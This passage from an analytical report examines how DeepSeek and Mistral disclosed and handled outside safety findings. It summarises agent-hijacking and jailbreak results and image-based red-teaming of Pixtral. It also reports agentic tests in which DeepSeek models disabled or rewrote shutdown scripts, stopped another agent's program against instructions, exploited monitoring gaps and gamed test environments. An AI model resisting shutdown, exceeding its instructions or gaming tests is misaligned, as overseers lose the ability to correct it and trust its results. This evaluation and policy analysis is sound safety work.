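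DeepSeek also built an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, which it trained only on reasoning data, without the human alignment data used for the standard model. DeepSeek compared the two models only on accuracy and output length. The lack of a safety comparison is harder to understand given its earlier tests, in which R1 alone had given unsafe answers under jailbreaks more than twice as often as V3. Testing the safety of Speciale against the standard V3.2 could have helped show whether heavy reasoning training makes a model easier to manipulate.

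DeepSeek probably still had the right people for the testing. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists a Yu Wu among its authors, presumably the head of alignment who had handled the correspondence with *Nature*'s referees.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) accompanied the preview of V4 in April 2026. Its table of contents has no section on safety, and its chapters on later training and evaluation contain no safety tests. The main comparison has 22 scores, and several pages then cover tests that DeepSeek designed to reflect how people use its products, including Chinese writing, web search and 30 office tasks from 13 industries. DeepSeek also asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model. The limitations in the conclusion are the model's complicated architecture and the team's incomplete understanding of why two training techniques work.

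Cost can't explain the omission. For a single programming benchmark, the team had the model write 32 solutions to each of 114 problems, or 3,648 in all, more than three times the number of questions in the in-house safety set.

DeepSeek formally released V4 Pro on 13 August 2026. It promoted the new version's agent abilities and announced higher prices, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, could trace the benchmark scores only to DeepSeek's group on the messaging service WeChat, from which users had copied them to Reddit and Hacker News. A hosting company's copy of the model card, FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, introduces the model with a table of capability benchmarks. No safety results for this version are known, but their absence is less certain than for earlier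 releases because the documentation is so scattered.

| Release | Date | Capability results | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, *Nature* version | September 2025 | Mathematics, coding, general knowledge | Six public benchmarks, in-house questions, 50 languages, jailbreaks |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 17 scores | None |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 19 scores | None |
| V4 preview | April 2026 | 22 scores, plus in-house tests of writing, search, office work and coding | None in the training and evaluation chapters |
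| V4 Pro, finished version | August 2026 | Benchmark table focused on capability | None known |

The only document in the table with safety tests is the peer-reviewed paper, and R1's preprint had none before the referees saw it. This is consistent with the referees having got DeepSeek to add the safety report, and with their influence having ended when *Nature* accepted the paper. A single refereed paper isn't enough to prove this, and DeepSeek may have continued testing in private, but its public documents from this period do not show lasting internal testing.

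### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, 13 days after the *Nature* paper. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of its 19 benchmarks, 13 measured performance. Some were public. CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies, so developers could not have trained on those in advance.

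One of the security tests covered agent hijacking, a danger that DeepSeek's safety report had left out. An attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as emails or web pages, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those built on the American frontier models.

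The ratio alone does not show how often the attacks worked. R1-0528 would have obeyed 12% of the planted instructions if the American models obeyed 1%, and 60% if they obeyed 5%. Either rate would worry a company that gives an agent access to its email, but at 60% the agent would be close to unusable.

The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because CAISI gave rates for both DeepSeek's model and the American ones. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek had published a similar result two weeks earlier in the *Nature* supplement, where the original R1, without guardrails, gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts. This makes CAISI's result harder to dismiss as American propaganda. The two tests used different questions, attacks and versions of the model, so the gap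 between 85.9% and 94% does not mean that R1-0528 was worse.

CAISI described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model. That implies that V3.1, which DeepSeek released almost three months later and promoted for agent work, was at least as easy to attack. DeepSeek had apparently made its newer model better at using tools without making it more resistant to misuse.

NIST published no response from DeepSeek with the results, and the company does not appear to have answered them elsewhere. Its next technical report, on V3.2, came out two months after CAISI's findings and includes no test of hijacking. DeepSeek had trained the model on about 85,000 agent tasks, more than half of them involving web search, in which an agent routinely reads text written by strangers. The report does cite two independent evaluations, run after an experimental release in September, and scores from a public site where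 users compare models, to show that a new design had not harmed the model's handling of long texts. So DeepSeek was following outside tests and was willing to cite them in support of its claims about capability.

### CAISI's evaluation of V4

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, covers the April preview and reports only capability and cost. It includes no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship, and gives no reason for leaving them out. CAISI may have run such tests without publishing them, but the published evaluation doesn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the security weaknesses that CAISI documented in 2025.

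The closest thing to a safety result is V4 Pro's score on CAISI's cyber skill benchmark, which has 285 hard exercises from a hacking practice platform. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32%, compared with 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The score is relevant to dangerous capability because a model that can't break into a practice system is unlikely to be much help with a real attack. But CAISI presented it as one part of a general ranking, and did not examine whether V4 Pro would refuse to help a criminal or how much a novice could achieve with its help.

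How V4 Pro compared with American models also depended on who chose the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, it looked about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, which the agency had fixed in advance and some of which were private, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores and did not accuse the company of false figures, so the difference probably came mostly from the choice of benchmarks. Any safety tests that DeepSeek selected for itself, including those in the R1 paper, would call for caution for the same reason.

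### Security tests of V4 Pro by others

Two other outside tests partly filled the gap. In *Security Stress Test*, the non-profit FAR.AI found that V4 Pro refused direct harmful requests but still had a publicly known weakness from the previous model. FAR.AI did not report whether it had contacted DeepSeek or received a reply.

That finding is useful evidence about how DeepSeek tests its models internally. Software companies commonly keep a list of past faults and check each new version against it, a practice called regression testing. This takes less work than most safety testing because someone else has already found the fault. If DeepSeek kept such a list for jailbreaks, either this one was not on it or the company knew that V4 Pro was still vulnerable and released the preview anyway.

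The cloud company Ubicloud compared V4 Pro with three other models on published benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 59 out of 100 on resistance to prompt injection, the planted instructions used to hijack agents. Claude Opus 4.8, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra all scored above 99. Ubicloud used subsets of the benchmarks, and a vendor's comparison deserves less weight than a government laboratory's, but a gap of 40 points is unlikely to be noise. It also matches the weakness CAISI had reported in DeepSeek's earlier models. Kimi and Nemotron also have open weights, and Kimi is Chinese, so neither open release nor Chinese origin explains DeepSeek's low score.

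V4 Pro did much better on Ubicloud's jailbreak tests, scoring 93.5, though the other models scored 99.5 or more. This does not contradict FAR.AI's findings, because Ubicloud used standard attacks from a published benchmark, and a model can resist those while remaining vulnerable to an attack developed specifically for DeepSeek's models. The score may reflect real progress since R1, but it may also reflect overfitting, since any developer can train a model on public attacks.

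### Fangcun AI and the shutdown tests

The most detailed evidence of improvement comes from China. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a later and smaller model, V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October 2026. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters story, called this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. The model was also in heavy use. In the week after its release it was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

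Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of how the model behaved as an agent, to see whether it exceeded its instructions, evaded human oversight or improperly influenced people. These mostly test what a model does on its own initiative, whereas the R1 safety report tested what R1 would do for a user with bad intentions. Fangcun found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including ones involving blackmail, access to potentially dangerous tools and explicit instructions to allow a shutdown.

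Serious problems remained. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but the rate fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere. It could also exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions. The Fangcun researchers wrote that when work stalls or a bare warning arrives, "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

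The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was not trying to avoid shutdown above all else, since a plain instruction nearly always stopped it from resisting. It seems to have treated the shutdown software as an obstacle to its task unless told otherwise. That is less alarming than a model trying to preserve itself, but the practical risk remains because people who deploy agents will not always think to add the instruction. The memory incident is also a reason not to rely on instructions alone, since the model broke one in that case.

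Fangcun said that it took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It ran its tests between 4 and 25 October through the interface open to any paying developer. The model came out on 17 October, so Fangcun had at most about nine days with the public release and presumably spent some of the earlier period on older versions. It tested the hosted service, so its results may not hold for copies that people run themselves.

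Fangcun also raised a more basic problem, which is that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. If V4.1 Flash recognises tests more often than earlier versions did, some of its apparent improvement could be limited to tests. Test awareness makes the failures more convincing than the successes, because a model that disables shutdown software when it suspects a test is unlikely to behave better when it doesn't suspect one.

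DeepSeek had not responded to the news agency's request for comment by the time the story appeared. Many companies miss a reporter's deadline, so this does not show that DeepSeek refused to comment.

### Whether politics explains the silence

DeepSeek had good reasons not to answer CAISI. In the 2025 release, Lutnick used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The release also listed security failures and reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. DeepSeek could hardly have promised to correct those narratives, because its guardrails require answers to comply with local policies and laws. If it had replied only about security, reporters would probably have asked about censorship, and American officials could have quoted any admission to argue for restricting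 its products.

This explains the missing reply better than the missing tests. DeepSeek could have included a hijacking benchmark in the V3.2 or V4 report without mentioning CAISI, just as it used HarmBench in the *Nature* supplement without mentioning Cisco. If it had improved on this known weakness, it would even have had a reason to publish the new figures, since foreign businesses that were nervous about its agents could have seen them.

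DeepSeek also stayed silent when the questions were not framed as a contest between nations. Fangcun is Chinese, and Science News had asked about a scientific dispute over how R1 reasons. DeepSeek seems to say little to outsiders in general. Commercial caution may have added to the habit. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company was trying to regain ground against domestic rivals while raising money. If, as Sun suggests, Chinese investors and regulators react badly to a company that publicises its models' risks, DeepSeek would have had even more reason to stay quiet then.

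### Improvement without disclosure

DeepSeek may have made its models safer without telling anyone, just as it reportedly kept its evaluation of severe risks private. V4 Pro's refusal of direct harmful requests and V4.1 Flash's better results in Fangcun's tests are consistent with this. Without guardrails, R1 had answered about a quarter of DeepSeek's plain harmful questions unsafely, but FAR.AI tested V4 Pro with different questions, so comparing the two results can't measure the size of any improvement.

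Some of the gains could have come from ordinary product development. DeepSeek trained a specialist model for following instructions and merged its abilities into V4, because customers want a model that does what they ask. A model that follows instructions more closely will also allow a shutdown more reliably when told to. Shutdown is one of the scenarios in which Fangcun found V4.1 Flash better than its predecessors. The drop in blackmail attempts is harder to explain this way and looks more like the result of deliberate safety training.

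DeepSeek may well have been doing safety work of its own in 2026, but it does not seem to have taken its priorities from CAISI or FAR.AI. If it had been quietly working through outsiders' reports, it would probably have started with faults that were public, specific and easy to check. Yet a jailbreak known from V3.2 still worked on V4 Pro, and V4 Pro remained far behind its rivals on prompt injection months after CAISI had published the hijacking result. The improvements that Fangcun found concern blackmail, dangerous tools and shutdown, which neither CAISI's 2025 findings nor FAR.AI's had covered.

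## DeepSeek in late 2026: a commissioned assessment and a release policy

In late 2026, DeepSeek did two things for the first time. It paid an outside group to look for severe risks in its flagship model, V4 Pro. Eight days after the group published its findings, DeepSeek posted a policy that set conditions for releasing future models. Commissioning an outside test and adopting a standing rule are the top two steps on the scale of responses. At the time, DeepSeek had published no known safety tests of its own on a V4 model.

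### The terms of the assessment

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety, did the testing. According to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek commissioned the work but left Concordia to choose the tests, carry them out and draw the conclusions. The two sides agreed on the fee in advance so that it would not depend on the outcome. According to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026), Concordia told the *South China Morning Post* that DeepSeek had agreed beforehand not to review, change or block the findings.

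These terms remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. DeepSeek still chose whom to hire, and a consultancy may hope for more work from a client. The account of the terms also comes only from Concordia, since DeepSeek did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. However, Concordia published several results that reflect badly on V4 Pro. It also has relevant experience, as it runs a public platform that monitors severe risks in leading models, and in 2026 the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators.

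Concordia had black-box access, meaning it sent prompts to V4 Pro and studied the answers without examining the model's internal workings. Such a test cannot show how the model would behave after a user had retrained the downloaded weights. But Concordia tested the model both with and without additional guardrails, so its results cover the simpler case of someone who runs the downloaded model unaltered and without added filters.

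The assessment covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia compared the August version of the model, V4 Pro 0813, with the April preview and with three rivals: Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

### What Concordia found

In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and the best open-weight models. Concordia worried most about misuse for cyberattacks and in biology. V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software weaknesses, which makes it easier for less skilled people to break into systems. It could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

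In biology, V4 Pro did better than human baselines on some benchmarks. Concordia judged that it might make some tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses easier for people who lack the knowledge, such as working out why a laboratory procedure had failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences. This finding is more serious than anything in DeepSeek's safety report on R1, which measured only whether R1 would answer, but it does not demonstrate uplift because it rests on benchmark scores. In chemistry, V4 Pro showed extensive knowledge but did not match the strongest models in the comparison on advanced reasoning or on knowledge of hazardous compounds.

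The results on manipulation were mixed. People could spot V4 Pro's attempts at covert manipulation more easily than the April version's. V4 Pro also refused much more often to persuade people on harmful topics, though still clearly less often than the other models.

Concordia found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is close to the 39% that Fangcun AI had reported for V4.1 Flash, a different model.

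V4 Pro was weakest at resisting jailbreaks. Concordia used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes approach based on the model's responses, and V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area with the smallest gain, they restored less than half of the loss. DeepSeek's 2025 tests had more reassuring results, with R1's guardrails holding the unsafe rate to 4.3%, but those tests used a fixed set of jailbreak templates.

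V4 Pro was as safe as comparable open-weight models or safer with guardrails on, but it broke safety rules much more often without them. Concordia concluded more generally that a model with weaker dangerous capabilities is not necessarily less risky to deploy. A moderately capable model that complies after a few attempts could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that keeps refusing. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), a French trade-press article, presented the findings as a problem for businesses that prefer to host models themselves.

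Concordia qualified some of these figures because V4 Pro often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, especially on standard benchmarks for misaligned behaviour by agents and for resistance to shutdown. Such recognition can make a model behave better than usual, but it may also lead the model to treat a shutdown script as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Concordia found few exact shortcuts, but it did see some tendency in V4 Pro to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. The 40% figure therefore shows that the model can tamper with a shutdown script, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

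### Why the timing limits the assessment's effect

DeepSeek put the finished V4 Pro online on 13 August, and Concordia published its assessment 104 days later, on 25 November. Anyone who downloaded the model in between did so without the findings. Concordia did not say when its testing began, and there is no sign that DeepSeek had any results when it decided to release the model.

Tencent, another Chinese developer, showed that testing a model before release was practical. Stan reported that it had worked with two safety companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test Hy4 before releasing it, also in November.

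The assessment does help answer the older question of whether DeepSeek had been making its models safer without saying so. Concordia found the August version substantially safer than the April one. DeepSeek must have made that improvement in the four months between them, before Concordia had published anything, and it seems to have told nobody outside the company how. This is better evidence of private safety work than the scattered results from earlier testers, because the same group tested both versions and compared them directly.

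### The release policy

On the evening of 3 December, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk" in the Transparency Center, a section of its website. DeepSeek uses the term for severe, far-reaching harm from advanced general-purpose models. Other developers often call this frontier risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) listed the policy's four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are the same as Concordia's five areas, except that chemical and biological risks are combined.

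The areas are broad. Manipulation includes persuading or deceiving large numbers of people and influencing individuals who make important decisions. Loss of control includes situations in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

DeepSeek distributes models through a hosted service, which people reach through the website or the paid interface, and by releasing open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explained that the company approves each separately. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas with the service's guardrails switched off.

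*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. For each area, DeepSeek's evaluators first establish what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the protections available in that form of release reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second step matters because a model that can deceive people poses a different risk from one that tends to.

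DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each area by comparing it with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and with leading models that companies offer only through controlled services.

- **L1** is for a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and release the weights after an ordinary assessment.
- **L2** is for a model that equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading controlled models. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which examines how close the model comes to a level of risk that the company has ruled out. It must also apply protections, preferably ones that still work after release, complete the tests without guardrails and consider releasing the model in stages. The company's ethics committee must then explicitly approve the release of the weights.
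- **L3** is for a model that equals or beats the leading controlled models. DeepSeek may not release the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally. The committee's approval is necessary here too.

According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), DeepSeek based its red lines on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published. There are five kinds of red line across the four areas. Each depends on where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what the model would enable them to do.

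For each possible harm, evaluators record how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why. They also record how much the model adds to existing risk and how much it contributes to a cumulative total. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not release the model. Its options then include pausing, substituting another version or removing the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

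A new AI science and technology ethics committee is responsible for oversight. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, it has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when it sees a need. It reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports on risk assessments and serious incidents.

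DeepSeek also promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. The card is to include technical details and a statement that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy. The statement must name the risk areas covered, summarise the test results (including any from outsiders), and give the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing the model.

### A model that is dangerous in only one area

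To see how the tiers work, suppose DeepSeek has trained a model that is ordinary in three areas but exceptionally good at breaking into computers. The scores in the table below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability. DeepSeek's policy does not prescribe such a scale.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading controlled model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
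| Cyberattacks | 65 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 60 | 75 | 48 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 40 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 60 | 30 | L1 |

The new model's average score is 50, compared with about 56 for the open-weight models, so it would look unremarkable under a rule based on averages. DeepSeek's rule picks up the cyberattack score because it assigns each tier separately. Real models can be this uneven. 中财网's *DeepSeek V4-Pro能力全球第二 Harness协同释放性价比* (2026), an item from a Chinese financial site, reported that the finished V4 Pro solved 96.4% of the problems in a well-known software-repair test, second only to Claude Opus 5, but Concordia found its offensive cyber abilities weaker than those of the best open-weight models.

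DeepSeek could first consider the invented model for its hosted service. If tests with the guardrails on showed that the filters stopped most requests for help with attacks, the company might approve the model for its website and paid interface. It would still have to decide separately whether to release the weights.

For that decision, DeepSeek would test the model without guardrails. The three L1 scores would require only the ordinary assessment, but the L3 score would trigger a red-line analysis. Evaluators might ask whether a criminal with little training could run the model on a rented server and use it to disable a hospital's network. If they concluded that this was well beyond the model's abilities, and recorded why, the committee could approve the release. If they found that it was only slightly beyond them, DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private.

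The company could also try to train away some of the dangerous ability. If the cyberattack score fell to 70, the model would move to L2, and DeepSeek could release the weights once it had met the conditions for that tier. At 60, it would be L1 in every area. However, DeepSeek might lose programmers who would otherwise pay for the model, because a model that is worse at finding security flaws may also be worse at fixing them.

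### How firmly the policy binds DeepSeek

A model's tier depends on what rivals have already released, so it can change even if the model does not. Suppose a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 85 for cyberattacks while DeepSeek is holding back its hypothetical model, which scores 82. DeepSeek's model would then be weaker than the strongest open-weight model and therefore L1. DeepSeek could release it after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

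There is a good argument for this. A criminal who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one, so withholding the weaker one would deny it to honest users without much improving safety. The argument fails if the stronger model should never have been released, because one developer's mistake lowers the standard for everyone who follows the same rule. Each new release may add little risk by itself, but the number of dangerous models available grows. DeepSeek partly accounts for this by recording a model's cumulative contribution to risk, but it has to compare that risk with a red line only in the two higher tiers.

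Concordia's results suggest how lenient the lowest tier, L1, could be. V4 Pro would probably have been rated L1 in all five areas, since it was weaker than the best open-weight models in each. The tiers rank only what a model can do, so its losses of 40 to 65 points under jailbreaks and its tampering with shutdown scripts, which concern its protections and behaviour, would not have raised its tier. DeepSeek could still have withheld the weights if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, but an L1 rating would have given it no reason to.

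The higher tiers rely heavily on expert judgement. ChinaTechNews pointed out that DeepSeek set no fixed numerical limits, and 程 asked how the company would quantify a safety margin. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same results showed a "sufficient" margin. Fixed limits also have problems, because a benchmark score that once signalled danger can become commonplace within months, and a fixed number may miss a risk that nobody foresaw. But judgement is easier to trust when outsiders can see the reasoning, and ChinaTechNews noted that DeepSeek did not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for top-tier models. Readers of a model card would see the company's conclusions but could not check most of the evidence.

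DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself, through a committee of its own staff. Some members come from the product and operations teams, which have reason to want a launch to go ahead. DeepSeek has given the committee some protection from this pressure by requiring the teams that evaluate models to be organisationally independent of those that manage releases. However, the policy doesn't guarantee a seat for any outside expert or give anyone outside the company the power to stop a release. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 刘 (2026) doubted whether companies would strictly apply their own safety commitments when these conflicted with their commercial interests.

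DeepSeek lists licence terms and acceptable-use rules among its promised protections for open weights, but these already look weak. It has released its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which does not forbid harmful uses, and someone planning a cyberattack would probably ignore a licence that did.

观察者网 reported on 4 December, one day after publication, that the summary had disappeared from the Transparency Center. Its report showed images of the page from both days and relied on copies that social media users had saved. It gave no reason for the removal, and DeepSeek is not known to have given one. DeepSeek may have wanted to reword the policy, because some developers had taken it as a sign that the company would stop releasing open weights. It may also have posted the file too early or changed its mind. The internal framework that the summary described could remain in force, but removing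 the public text would make it harder for outsiders to hold DeepSeek to its promises.

The simplest test of the policy will be whether the next model card contains the promised statement. As of 5 December, two days after the policy appeared, no later DeepSeek release was known to include one. V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash came out before the policy, so their lack of a statement does not violate it.

### DeepSeek's reasons and the findings it answers

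In the policy's opening passage, reproduced in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek wrote that models' abilities had risen sharply and that a growing body of research suggested the most advanced ones might now be able to cause systemic harm. The company wanted a systematic, practical method, which it could revise over time, for identifying, measuring and reducing such risks, and it did not present the policy as a reply to its critics.

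The company also defended open weights at length. It argued that they speed up research and innovation, let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, and let organisations keep their data on their own machines. It added that defenders can adapt an open model to their needs, so they do not all depend on a single provider. DeepSeek said it aimed to manage the risks of release while preserving these benefits, and it did not treat openness as a risk in itself.

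Even so, several parts of the policy correspond to weaknesses that outsiders, or DeepSeek's own published tests, had exposed.

| Earlier finding | Related promise in the policy | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| R1's guardrails protected the hosted service but not the weights | Tests without guardrails before any release of weights | How poor a result would stop a release |
| Anthropic's chief executive said R1 would generate information about biological weapons | Assessment of chemical and biological risks | How much of the evidence DeepSeek will publish |
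| A jailbreak known from V3.2 still worked on V4 Pro | Monitoring of public reports and research on released models, and a contact channel for problems | Whether each new model must pass tests for old faults |
| V4 models interfered with their own shutdown | Assessment of loss of control | Whether the model will recognise the tests |
| Users could remove R1's safeguards by retraining it | Preference for protections that still work after release | Whether DeepSeek will test retrained copies |
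| Release documents from V3.1 to the V4 preview had no safety results | A statement with a summary of results in every model card | Whether the statement will appear |
| Attackers could hijack DeepSeek's agents with planted instructions | No direct counterpart among the four risk areas | Whether DeepSeek tests for hijacking elsewhere |

DeepSeek's promise to monitor outside reports is small, but if the company keeps it, staff will have to read outside findings routinely, whether or not the company replies to them. DeepSeek also promised to investigate unexpected drops in its own safety measurements and to adjust its training data or methods in response.

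The correspondence in the other rows is weaker evidence of outside influence than it looks. Most developers that assess severe risks look at cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so DeepSeek would probably have chosen those areas without any criticism of R1. Its interest in them also seems to predate the latest findings. The private evaluation that Chang and Hsiao described in September 2025 covered risks to public safety and "social stability". Social stability is a long-standing concern of the Chinese government, and Chinese regulation may have helped prompt the new policy. The EU's AI Act, which also uses the term "systemic risk", may have helped too. Other companies were moving in the same direction. 观察者网 noted that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

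DeepSeek probably planned the assessment and the policy together, or at least worked on both during the same months. The policy came out eight days after Concordia published its results, which is very little time to write a detailed procedure and set up a committee.

Concordia had the clearest outside influence on DeepSeek, and it came more through cooperation than through public criticism. DeepSeek hired Concordia to test its model and adopted red lines that Concordia had helped to write. By the end of 2026, DeepSeek therefore had a working relationship with a safety organisation, which it had lacked when it released R1. However, an evaluator that helped to write a client's standards may be slow to find fault with them.

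CAISI, by contrast, had little visible influence on the policy. Agent hijacking, a central concern of its 2025 evaluation, mainly harms the person or company using the agent, so it fits poorly into a policy about large-scale harm. DeepSeek could fully follow its new procedure and still release an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email.

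## Mistral: the Pixtral report and what followed

Mistral had fewer reasons than DeepSeek to ignore its critics. It is European, so American testers had little cause to treat it as an adversary, and it had made public safety promises before outsiders found serious faults in its models. In May 2025, Enkrypt AI, the security vendor that had tested DeepSeek R1 a few months earlier, reported that two Mistral models readily produced text about child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction.

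### What Enkrypt tested

The two models, Pixtral-12b and the much larger Pixtral-Large, accept images as well as text and answer in text. Testers for Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) accessed Pixtral-12b through Mistral's platform and Pixtral-Large through Amazon Bedrock, a service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts other companies' models. Mistral and Amazon could both have run guardrails on these services, but any filters that were active did not stop most of the attacks.

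Enkrypt wrote 500 prompts on child sexual exploitation, covering four subjects that included grooming and blackmail, and another 200 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The testers converted each prompt into an image-text pair. In a press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) said that the harmful instruction was inside the image file and that the visible text looked harmless. A filter that reads only what the user types would miss such an attack.

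Human reviewers helped score the answers. For child exploitation, they looked for implicit compliance, suggestive language and failure to break off the conversation. For CBRN, they considered the quality and relevance of the answer and whether it broke a policy. In the redacted answers on child exploitation that Enkrypt published, both models supplied the content with a warning that the conduct was illegal and unethical. Pixtral-Large put the warning at the start and Pixtral-12b at the end. Enkrypt was right to count these as failures, because someone who wants the content can ignore the warning.

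On average, 68% of the prompts produced harmful content, and the rate for CBRN prompts was 90%. Enkrypt reported that the Pixtral models were 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text about child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times as likely to produce dangerous CBRN content.

These are content-safety results. Enkrypt did not report checking whether the weapons instructions would work, or whether they gave a novice more help than a library or search engine would. It also describes the CBRN test inconsistently. One passage lists chemistry, biology, radiology and nuclear science, while another lists chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, so it is unclear which requests the 90% covers.

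### The rates behind the multiples

Headlines focused on the multiples, which give little indication of how often the Pixtral models failed. Enkrypt's other figures allow a rough estimate of the failure rates for both the Pixtral models and the models they were compared with.

If Pixtral-Large was 60 times as likely as GPT-4o to produce exploitation text, GPT-4o's rate was at most about 1.7% (100 ÷ 60), or 8 of the 500 prompts, because Pixtral-Large's rate could not exceed 100%.

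The overall average of 68% narrows the estimate. If Enkrypt averaged over all 700 prompts, 476 attacks succeeded. The 90% rate for CBRN accounts for 180 of them, so the other 296 came from the 500 exploitation prompts, a success rate of 59%. If Enkrypt instead weighted the two categories equally, the exploitation rate was 46%, because 46 and 90 average to 68. Dividing the two exploitation rates by 60 gives a comparison rate of 0.8% to 1.0%, or four or five of the 500 prompts.

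| Subject and multiple | Highest possible rate for the comparison models | Estimated rate for the comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation, 60 times | 1.7% (8 of 500) | 0.8–1.0% (4 or 5 of 500) |
| CBRN, 40 times | 2.5% (5 of 200) | 2.3% (4 or 5 of 200) |
| CBRN, 18 times | 5.6% (11 of 200) | 5.0% (10 of 200) |

The estimates assume that the two Pixtral models behaved alike, which may be wrong. The figure of 60 covers both models in the press release, but only Pixtral-Large in the detailed findings. Enkrypt also gave the CBRN multiple as 40 in its summary and as 18 in its findings on Pixtral-Large, without explaining the difference.

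A multiple based on so few failures is unstable. Suppose Pixtral-Large failed on 300 of the 500 prompts and GPT-4o on five, which gives a multiple of 60. Three more failures by GPT-4o would lower the multiple to 37.5, and three fewer would raise it to 150, though Pixtral-Large would be equally dangerous in each case. A 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's true failure rate would run from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 185.

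Enkrypt had also presented its R1 findings as a multiple of o1's rate. The estimated failure rate of 46% to 59% is much more useful to someone deciding whether to use Pixtral. A model that produces child exploitation text in about half of all attempts to obtain it has a serious fault, whatever GPT-4o's rate is.

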